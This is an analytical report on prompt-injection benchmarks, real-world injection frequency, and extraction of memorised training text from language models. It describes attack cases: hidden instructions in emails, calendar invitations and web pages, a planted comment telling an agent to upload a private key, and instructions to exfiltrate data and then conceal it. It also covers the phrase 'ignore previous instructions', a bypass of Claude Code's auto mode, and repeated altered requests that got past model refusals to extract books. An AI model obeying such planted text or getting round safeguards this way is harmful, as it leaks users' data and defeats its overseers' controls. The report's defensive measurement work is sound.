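The successful attacks were spread across many strategies. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, whose success rates ranged only from 1.6%, for emotional appeals, to 4.3%, for text that imitates the model's own reasoning. The success of such imitation fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a passage partly by its style. Even a filter that caught all imitated reasoning would miss most of the successful attacks.

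### Three figures for Claude Opus 4.5

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Rates for competing models reached 92%.

If the attempts were independent, the formula for repeated tries would predict

1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 ≈ 38%

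1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 99%

The reported figures are lower, especially at a hundred attempts. The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose 63% of scenarios have a weakness that each attempt exploits with a probability of 7.5%, and the other 37% have none. Then the share of scenarios beaten within k attempts is

0.63 × (1 − (1 − 0.075)^k)

This gives 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly the reported figures. Extra attempts make no difference in scenarios where an attack has already succeeded or cannot succeed. Similarity between attempts would lower the figures further.

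Other mixtures would fit the three numbers equally well, so the model may not have been immune in any scenario. If attacks on the hard 37% worked once in 10,000 attempts, the result at a hundred attempts would hardly change. After 10,000 attempts, however, the attacker would have beaten about 86% of all scenarios, so we can't infer what a patient attacker could do from a curve that seems to level off at a hundred attempts.

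Success rates also depend on which attacks the test includes. The figures come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a selection from an earlier competition of attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic published one set of results for indirect injections alone and another that added direct attacks and jailbreaks, which raised the success rates. It later corrected some of the grading and reported an attack success rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after a hundred indirect attempts.

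The 63% is therefore probably due to the broader set, although the new grading could explain part of the difference. Either way, it is a poor estimate of the danger from a hostile email. The 16.5% is a better estimate, but it is still too high for an assistant that anyone can write to a hundred times.

### Results for coding, screen control and browsing

A model can be much safer in one kind of work than in another. Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 withstood every coding attack in Anthropic's February 2026 tests, with 200 attempts per scenario. When the model controlled a screen with extended thinking on, attacks from the stronger version of Shade succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

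The browsing test gave an automated attacker ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. Without extended thinking, Opus 4.6 failed at least once in 2.83% of scenarios with no added safeguards, and in 0.77% with Anthropic's new safeguards. The rate with the previous safeguards was lower, at 0.26%, but Anthropic replaced them because the new ones raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in ordinary use.

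Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares that model with Opus 4.8 on the same tests. The percentages below are the share of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on, and the brackets give the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and screen control, and ten in browsing.

| Use | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
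|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Screen control | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Safeguards made far more difference in browsing than in the other two uses, which may be mainly because the safeguards themselves differed. In coding and screen control, Anthropic added only detectors that inspect incoming text. In browsing it used auto mode, which combines those detectors with the classifier that blocks dangerous actions. VentureBeat's figure of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with safeguards came from that model's system card, a different set of results from the 0.08% here.

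The system cards' results for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 are not directly comparable because the attacks changed. The share of successful attack attempts rose from 0.29% to 31.5% in browsing and from zero to 7.03% in coding. For the browsing test, Anthropic had replaced the automated attacker with attacks by professional testers in a different set of scenarios. The Opus 5 results for coding also rely on an attacker trained on a more recent group of models. Opus 4.8 may have been weaker than its predecessor, or the attackers may have improved. A company choosing between two models needs results from the same test, run at the same time.

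### Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on a shared set of attacks

Claude models had nearly perfect scores on the old Gray Swan benchmark, so Anthropic replaced it with a harder one based on the public competition. The new benchmark has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on the same benchmark. The table's third column is calculated from the one-attempt figure using the formula for independent attempts.

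| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts, if independent | Fifteen attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

A single attack attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than fifteen attempts on Opus 5. Among models from companies other than Anthropic, Muse Spark had the lowest attack success rate, at 16.5% after fifteen attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* also reports a rate of 2.8% for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's more capable general model.

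Anthropic ran the comparison, but the set-up did not obviously favour its Claude models. It tested them without extra safeguards and tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. The main limitation is that the attacks were fixed. Opus 5's 2.0% is the chance of success for an attacker who draws fifteen attacks from an existing collection, and one who studied Opus 5 and wrote fifteen new attacks might do better.

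### Capability alone does not bring robustness

There is only weak evidence that injection will fade as models become more capable in general. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that work by typing commands into a computer. It gave the agents 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying a program, and hid attacks in files, settings and program output. One attack was a comment in a script instructing the agent to upload a private key that gives access to other machines.

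Across 41,824 attacked runs, some with defences and some without, how well the agent resisted depended heavily on the model. Average attack success was 19.6% when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when fixed checks did. By the language model's judgements, rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, correlated weakly with attack success (−0.28) and accounted for about 8% of the variation between models. With only 19 models, that correlation could be due to chance.

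Dziemian and colleagues found nearly the same correlation, −0.31, using a science test and the 13 models in their competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. The researchers concluded that a company's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

A company's more capable models are often its safer ones. This was true of the three Claude 4.5 models in the competition and of GPT-5.6. Given fifteen attempts, 30.4% of attackers succeeded against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, the smaller versions of GPT-5.6. But in Anthropic's browsing test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against the powerful Claude Mythos 5 and only 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5.

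Longer reasoning is no more reliable as a defence. In Opus 4.8, extended thinking cut the attack success rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in browsing from 17.8% to 31.5%. Anthropic saw a similar rise for Opus 4.6 on the older Gray Swan benchmark and could not explain it.

INFUSE also tested stricter written instructions, using attacks that came from prepared templates and did not adapt to the instructions. On a group of runs where attacks usually succeeded, the stricter instructions cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models also became less useful. Separate safety classifiers only reduced it to about 44%. Spotlighting had looked even better against fixed attacks, but it did worse when Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt.

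### Attacks that change the task without replacing it

Most of these tests use planted commands that tell the agent to do a different task. But an attacker can sometimes succeed by lying about the task the agent is already doing. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that settles refund disputes for an online marketplace. The company's records allow a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence mentions an invented policy that adds $175 for repairs. The agent uses the right tool for its assigned task but refunds $1,074.99.

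Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a false statement is an injection when it influences a decision that its author has no authority over, such as the amount of a refund. If the user asks only what reason the buyer gave, the buyer is entitled to answer, and a lie is ordinary misinformation. In all 90 of their cases, the user states which source should settle the matter, so a careful agent could get it right.

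For each case, the researchers wrote several attacks aimed at the same harmful result. Some demanded it outright, while others misstated a rule, a fact, the meaning of a number or the options available. They tried these on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. A defence that finds and removes suspicious text cut the success rate of plain demands to 2.4%, but false statements of fact still worked 12.1% of the time. A defence that restricts tool calls only reduced the success rate of attacks from 17.0% to 15.4%.

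These attacks are a problem for both of the main approaches to security. Classifiers and trained models learn to spot commands from strangers, and these attacks may contain none. Rules about tools don't stop them either, because the agent is supposed to use the refund tool. A rule that the amount must come from the company's own records would help, but only if someone had anticipated the need for it. A low success rate for planted commands therefore shows little about how an agent will handle evidence from people with a stake in its decision.

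### Whether some products have nearly solved the problem

The case for optimism is strongest for Claude's coding and browser products with auto mode on. The browsing result supports it, and so does a test Anthropic commissioned, in which the firm Trajectory Labs attacked Claude Code in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison relays that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The 6,000 failed attempts that Willison discussed are also encouraging. They came from an independent challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, in which about 2,000 people emailed his personal AI assistant, running on Opus 4.6, to try to make it reveal a secret.

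These results are impressive and involve more than one kind of attacker. The assistant in Irarrázaval's challenge had little more than a trained model and a few lines of instructions to protect it. A casual attacker who copies a known trick would probably not succeed against such a system. That is a real change from the competition a few months earlier, in which every model failed repeatedly.

The test on 129 browsing scenarios, like the one on 6,000 emails, could have missed some failures. If the attacker could find a weakness in 2.3% of all scenarios like Anthropic's, a random sample of 129 would include none of those vulnerable scenarios about 5% of the time. A stronger attacker could also succeed much more often, as happened when the result for Opus 4.5 rose from zero to 78.6%.

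Some of the tests were also less adaptive than their names suggest. For coding, Shade learned its attacks on earlier models before Anthropic ran it against Opus 5. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks which beat weak models rarely work on strong ones, so this method would tend to overstate a strong new model's resistance. In screen control, by contrast, the attacker trained directly on the test scenarios. When Anthropic published the results, it was still setting up the bug bounty that would pay outsiders to attack Opus 5 itself.

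Rehberger, an experienced outsider, found a way past auto mode within weeks. In August 2026 he got Claude Code to unpack an archive and run ordinary-looking code that loaded a malicious file from the archive. He says this worked 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison accepts a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed a planted instruction. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the zero result for injection, but it would harm the user just as much.

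Even Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt would mean about twenty successes in 10,000 mailboxes, and a real mass mailing could succeed more often. The rate is an average over 1,130 attacks, most of which presumably never work on Opus 5. A sensible attacker would test emails on their own account and send only one that had already worked. In the competition, attacks that had already succeeded on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, though they were retried only on the same conversation. Real inboxes vary, so a mass mailing would have a lower success rate than that, but it could still be far above 0.2%.

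Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Attackers can avoid some of the risk of detection by rehearsing on a private account. A mass mailing still risks detection because it gives the provider thousands of copies of the attack, and the number of victims depends on how soon someone notices the copies.

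## How often prompt injection happens outside the laboratory

The danger of prompt injection to an ordinary user depends on how often attacks happen as well as how often they succeed, but there is much less evidence on how often they happen. One interpretation of that evidence is that injection has done little measured harm because criminals have easier ways to make money. Another is that the evidence is an early warning, because hostile text is already on web pages and in emails while assistants keep gaining access to more accounts.

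### Five quantities behind one question

Someone who asks how common prompt injection is could mean any of five things.

| Quantity | In the inbox example | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted texts | The stranger's email exists | Anyone able to search the place where it sits |
| Attempts that reach a model | The email enters an assistant's context | The platform |
| Compliance | The assistant forwards the messages | The platform, if it examines the tool calls |
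| Harm | The stranger reads or uses what arrives | The victim, if the victim finds out |
| Reported flaws | A researcher shows the company that this could happen | The company, and the public if someone publishes |

The first four are linked. Let N be the number of planted texts, v the average number of times a model reads each one, c the share of readings in which the model obeys, and h the share of those that hurt somebody. Then

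harmful events = N × v × c × h

The number of prompt injections doesn't measure the harm they do, because many injections can do almost none, while a single email can do a lot if thousands of assistants read it and follow the instructions in it.

The formula does not cover reported flaws. For example, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon's coding assistant. Crafted files in a project could make the assistant send out sensitive data after the user opened the project and messaged it. Such a report shows that harm was possible, but not that anyone was harmed.

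### Two scans of the public web

The best count of planted texts comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched these pages for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants, and found 27,860 matches. After grouping similar matches and reviewing them, they judged 12,075 to be real instructions to an AI. Most of the rest came from material such as tutorials, code samples and articles about prompt injection.

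The 12,075 texts were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and on 285 hosts, or about one in 87,000. The paper's headline total of 15,387 texts on 11,722 pages is higher because it includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search services for machines connected to the internet. The researchers searched those services for the telltale phrases, so the extra results help describe the texts but can't be used to calculate a rate.

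The next table sorts the full collection by aim. Some texts have more than one.

| Aim | Texts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
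| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 theft attempts targeted only the system's hidden instructions, and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 texts, classified as disruption, contained commands such as one to delete a database.

In the Common Crawl portion, site operators had added 81% of the texts to their own sites. Another 18% were in material that others had supplied for the site to host, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts. Most of the texts therefore seem to come from site owners who want to keep automated readers away, and few from strangers who plant traps on other people's sites.

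People would not have seen 87% of these texts. About 70% of all the texts were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as code comments, metadata and the headers a server sends ahead of the page. The other hidden texts were concealed within the page itself. But the model may not see hidden texts either. If a browsing tool reduces a page to its text before passing it on, it removes the headers and comments, and anything planted there never reaches the model as an attempted injection.

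The rate of one page in 124,000 could overstate or understate how often assistants encounter planted text. Planted texts were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, which assistants presumably open more often than obscure ones. But the archive leaves out most pages behind a login, and a phrase search misses disguised wording, text in most other languages and instructions inside images. A site could also show hostile text only to AI visitors and serve the archive's crawler a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

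For a study by Brunner, Liu and Pande published in April 2026, Google searched several editions of the same archive, also starting with telltale phrases. It then used Gemini to classify each suspicious passage as relevant to the page's subject or out of place, and people checked the results. Google found pranks, notes meant to guide AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to turn AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that streams endless text.

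Google saw few attempts at data theft, and those were crude. The example it published was a site owner's experiment. Google found no significant use of the stronger theft techniques that security researchers published in 2025. Some pages carried commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

The number of pages Google classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, it would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0). But Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600, and three months is a short time from which to project a trend. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated because agents are now more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

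The two scans agree on what the public web contains, but they searched the same archive in similar ways and would both miss whatever it lacks, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Khodayari and colleagues started from pages that had an injection in October 2025. Of those they could find in an older archive, about 66% already had one a year earlier. These figures cannot establish how fast the practice is spreading, because the study would have missed pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025.

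Researchers also disagree somewhat about who is behind the texts. Forcepoint, a security company, found the same wording on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. However, neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated coordinated campaign. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the texts in their study, but did not take it as evidence of coordination. One template appeared on 1,463 pages belonging to two hosts, a pattern that a site owner could produce alone by adding the same line to every page.

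### How often models obey the texts on real pages

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted texts work. They drew 100 different texts at random, took a page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the page in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

The page's format strongly affected how often models obeyed the injected instructions. They obeyed 3.9% of the time when they received plain text, 1.1% when they received the page's code or a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% when they received the server's entire raw response. Plain text removes the clues in code and structure that a passage was hidden. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, 8%. The commercial models obeyed in five of 800 trials.

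The rate for raw responses is low partly because in about a quarter of those trials the input was too long and the model produced nothing usable, which isn't evidence of resistance. In six trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction and still followed it.

The texts are crude, and nearly all of them simply order the model to drop its task. The rates describe today's web and would not predict the result of a text that someone had already tested on the same assistant.

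By a rough calculation, these texts pose little risk to one person. An assistant that opened 100 randomly chosen pages a day would meet about 0.3 planted texts a year (36,500 ÷ 124,000). At a compliance rate of 1.6%, it would obey one about every 200 years. If attempts at theft make up 13 in 15,387 of the texts and work as often as the others, the assistants of a million such users would together obey about four a year. Most of those would reveal only the assistant's hidden instructions.

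Evidence up to early 2026 suggests that prompt injection on public web pages causes little harm. The same calculation does not apply to email, because the attacker chooses whose assistant will read the text.

### What scans of public pages miss

Criminals have begun to target AI assistants as well as people with phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one such campaign, which the email security company Barracuda analysed. The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox.

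As with other corrupted summaries, limiting the assistant's tools would not prevent the damage, because the person causes it by opening the attachment. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Its other examples include an invoice email that contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's bank details.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes criminal forums that sell tools for making such messages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month and include generators for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, so an assistant may read it without the victim doing anything.

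Proofpoint sells protection against these attacks too, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but it is frank about the limits of its evidence. It doubts that an agent would even read the part of a PDF in which one tool places its text. Advertisements for such tools show that sellers expect customers, but they aren't evidence that the tools have ever stolen anything. Proofpoint also concedes that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection has come from research and speculation. It says real attacks are scarce because criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

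Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found more ambitious attempts in its monitoring data. Its report *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a scam page for "military glasses" with 24 injections intended to make an AI advertisement reviewer approve the page. Another site tried to make an agent buy a subscription. Unit 42 says that injection is "being actively weaponized", but it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advertisement checker in real use.

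Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker intended, because it can seldom see whether an attack worked. A single line on a web page telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, although Google considered a similar command unlikely to succeed. A rise in "critical" cases would be better evidence of what attackers want to do than of how much damage they cause.

Other security companies have reported further channels. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that ESET, an antivirus maker, saw a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. A toolset can do harm through ordinary malicious code, so ESET's finding can't simply be added to a count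 of injections.

Spies have also used prompt injection. *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a group that put a passage for language models into a malicious script, to interfere with defenders who use AI to examine code. The mention of nuclear weapons was presumably meant to make the model refuse to continue. This was a real attack by a capable group, but the injected text was meant to protect the malware from analysis, while the script itself did the harm. A scan of web pages would miss this injection. It would also miss the white-on-white text in a US court filing, which *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) compares to an old trick for manipulating search engines.

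Press reports often mix prompt injection with crimes in which AI is only the criminal's tool. In August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive covered Proofpoint's findings in the same article as MessiahGPT, a service that sellers advertised for writing malware. Using MessiahGPT does not involve hijacking a victim's assistant. Claw Times summarises a round-up of eight AI security incidents from early 2026. One was a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Claude to help them. Neither case belongs in a count of prompt injections. Cybersecurity Dive's article repeats Proofpoint's evidence, so the two count as one finding.

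### Confirmed victims and incident databases

Confirmed victims appear to be few. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put the number at a handful in May 2026. Darktrace sells protection against email attacks and would gain from a larger number, which makes its low figure more credible. However, the figure excludes victims whom nobody identified.

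Prompt injection also ranks low in the largest collection of incidents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On those data alone, injection would not have made the top ten in OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026). It came first in the published list, which gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to incident data, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security testing.

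OWASP attributes the gap to what it calls a defence effect. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, quotes its argument that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. The argument is plausible, and trained models and filters do stop most ordinary attempts. But the count would also be low if few criminals were trying. To tell these explanations apart, OWASP would need to know how many attempts the defences had stopped, which a database of incidents doesn't record.

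It is also unclear how well these records measure harm. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the incident data show what has caused real-world harm. But vulnerability databases mostly record weaknesses in products. One entry could represent a flaw that only its discoverer used, or one that exposed thousands of mailboxes.

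Some injections may also be recorded under OWASP's second category, "sensitive information disclosure". Prompt injection is a cause and disclosure is a result, so if a hostile email makes an assistant leak a file, whoever classifies the incident could reasonably choose either, particularly if the record describes the leak but not the email.

The email challenge that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood shows that injection attempts can do harm even when the model doesn't comply with them. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that processing the failed attacks cost him over $500, and that Google suspended the assistant's mail account, which took three days to restore. An incident database might record this as excessive use of resources, or might not record it at all.

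The experiment also shows how receiving many attacks can make a system look safer than it is. When the assistant processed emails in batches, a few obvious attacks led it to treat every later email as suspect, so Irarrázaval changed the set-up to give each email a fresh context. A real victim might receive one hostile message among ordinary ones. The participants were invited to attack, so their number doesn't indicate how many criminals would.

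### Why cases go unrecorded

An injection can succeed without the victim noticing, because the assistant acts from the user's own account and the attacker can tell it not to mention what it did. Proofpoint examined one calendar invitation that contained instructions for the agent to upload data and then delete those instructions. A company that later finds its data for sale may suspect a stolen password because it has no evidence that the assistant was involved.

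Some flaws are also never counted. A company can fix a product on its own servers without telling anyone, so there may be no public record unless the company or the discoverer publishes one. A model's general tendency to obey planted text is also hard to record in a vulnerability database. For example, the successful attacks in Gray Swan's public competition could count as thousands of flaws, as one per model, or as a single weakness that all the models share.

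Platforms could replace much of this guesswork with data, because they can see which emails and pages enter a model's context, what their classifiers flag, and which tools the model calls next. Google already keeps a catalogue of new attacks for Workspace. But its public study of real attacks used an outside archive of web pages, chosen because it was easy to access and let others repeat the work. The study contains no count from Gmail, where the inbox attack would take place.

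A provider could publish three totals for each product without revealing anyone's messages: how many hostile texts reached the model, how often the model began to follow them, and how often another safeguard stopped the action. If millions of attempts arrived and almost none succeeded, OWASP's explanation that defences are working would be right, but if few arrived, Proofpoint's explanation that criminals still prefer to deceive people would fit better.

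These totals would still omit attacks that neither the classifiers nor the model recognised. To estimate those, a provider could randomly sample sessions in which an assistant sent data to a new address, and have investigators trace what prompted it to do so. If they examined 3,000 such sessions and found no injection, the true share would probably be below 0.1%, since at 0.1% the chance of finding none would be only (1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05. A product that sends data to new addresses millions of times a year could still have thousands of thefts at a rate below 0.1%.

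## How much training data can be drawn out of deployed models

Unlike prompt injection, training-data extraction targets text stored in the model's weights, which every platform using the model shares.

Developers and the people suing them disagree about how much training data can be extracted from the models. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers say extraction violates their usage policies and "regurgitation" of training text is otherwise rare. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors suing for copyright infringement call the models giant copy machines, while the companies say the models contain only "statistical correlations".

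Both sides have real results to support them, partly because memorisation and extraction are different. A model has memorised a passage if its weights store it in some form. Extraction means getting the model to output that passage. Some stored text never comes out under any practical query, and a capable model can also produce text it never stored.

### Why models memorise some passages

Training raises the probability of a passage each time the passage appears in the training data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) calls repetition one of the strongest causes of memorisation. Larger models also memorise more, and a model reproduces more of a passage when the query includes more of the text that precedes it.

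A model's size can greatly affect how much training text can be extracted from it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*. The version with 7 billion weights could reproduce 240 of the book's passages almost exactly, and the version with 70 billion could reproduce 4,324.

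Unusual text is at risk for a different reason. A model can predict an ordinary sentence from general patterns of language, but it has to store a random serial number to predict it. This may be why some of the strings Carlini's team extracted from GPT-2 appeared in only one training document. Nobody can fully explain why a model stores one passage and not another.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% for the share of training sequences that models memorise. Much of that range could come from differences in how researchers test for memorisation.

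### Testing a model with the start of a passage

In the standard test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens (about 37 words) of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it reproduces the remaining 50 exactly. In the simplest version, the software always picks the most likely next token, so each passage gets a yes-or-no result.

Products usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same query can produce different answers. Probabilistic extraction measures how often the right continuation would come up. If x₁ to x₅₀ are the tokens in the query and x₅₁ to x₁₀₀ are the ones that should follow, the probability of an exact match is

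p = P(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀) × P(x₅₂ | x₁, …, x₅₁) × … × P(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉)

Anyone who has the weights can calculate this in one pass, without generating any text. The product is usually tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, p would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A p of 10% or more therefore means the model gave almost every correct token a probability close to 100%.

The formula for repeated tries works better here than it did for hostile emails, because each answer to the same query really is an independent draw. The chance that the passage appears at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, turn this round to find how many tries an attacker needs for a chosen chance of success q:

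n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

If a model produces a passage 1% of the time, 69 tries give an even chance of seeing it at least once, and 299 tries give a 95% chance. The yes-or-no test would probably record that passage as not memorised.

Requiring an exact match also misses a lot of extractable text. In one example from the near-verbatim study, Llama 1 reproduced a passage from *The Great Gatsby* verbatim 14.3% of the time. The yes-or-no test missed it because picking the most likely token at each step produced a slightly different version. When the researchers also counted versions that differed by up to five tokens, the probability rose to at least 71.6%. Many of the differences the researchers found were trivial, such as a space after a dash.

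Adding up every near match is impossible, since changing two of the 50 tokens gives more than a trillion versions. Cooper and colleagues instead follow the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and add up the near matches among those that finish, so the total can be too low but never too high. The table shows how much the method matters for OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data.

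| How the researchers counted a passage as extracted | Exact match | Up to five tokens different |
|---|---|---|
| The model produces it when always picking the likeliest token | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| The model produces it at least once in 1,000 tries on average | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The broadest count is about four times the narrowest for the same model and text. On Wikipedia passages written after the model's training, all four counts were close to zero. Counting near matches makes sense for a novel, which a reader would recognise despite a few changed words, but is less suitable for a phone number or password, where one wrong character can make the text useless.

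### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

GPT-2 only continued text, so Carlini's team could extract training passages by letting it write. Chatbots are harder to test because they have been further trained to answer questions instead of continuing text. Nasr's team overcame this in 2023 with an odd, repetitive request that eventually made ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that ChatGPT then produced training text 150 times more often than in normal operation. The longest passage it reproduced exactly was slightly over 4,000 characters.

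Companies have since worked on refusals and output filters, but the memorised text stays in the weights. In 2024 Rando and Tramèr extracted parts of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT after using OpenAI's customisation service to train it further on other data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, points out that this further training produces a different model from the one ordinary users get. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what the original weights contained, but not of what a ChatGPT user would see.

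### Whole books from models that anyone can download

Most early studies measured memorisation as an average over randomly chosen passages. That average can be the same whether a model has stored 1% of every book or all of one book in a hundred and nothing of the rest. The difference matters a great deal to authors and anyone else whose text is in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with public weights on 200 individual books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several companies had used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, took 100 tokens at each position and calculated the probability that a model given the first half would produce the second. This method produced about 27,000 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby* alone.

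Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It could produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from only the first few words. The researchers used a search method that returns the same result every time, so the copy did not depend on chance.

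These results don't fit either side's account in the lawsuits. A model that can reproduce a 300-page novel contains more than general statistics about language, but it failed on most of the 200 books, so it isn't a machine for copying books either. The results also depend on access to the model's weights. Users of a commercial chatbot can't choose the search method or see the probabilities, and they have to get past the provider's safeguards.

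### Four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether those safeguards make a difference by trying to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book and asked it to continue the original text. If it did, they kept asking for more without supplying anything else from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 initially refused, so the researchers sent many altered versions of the request until one worked.

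The team counted text as recovered only if it appeared in the right order, in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost includes the requests to continue but not the attempts to get started.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest nearly exact passage | Altered requests before one worked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
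| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | $119.97 |
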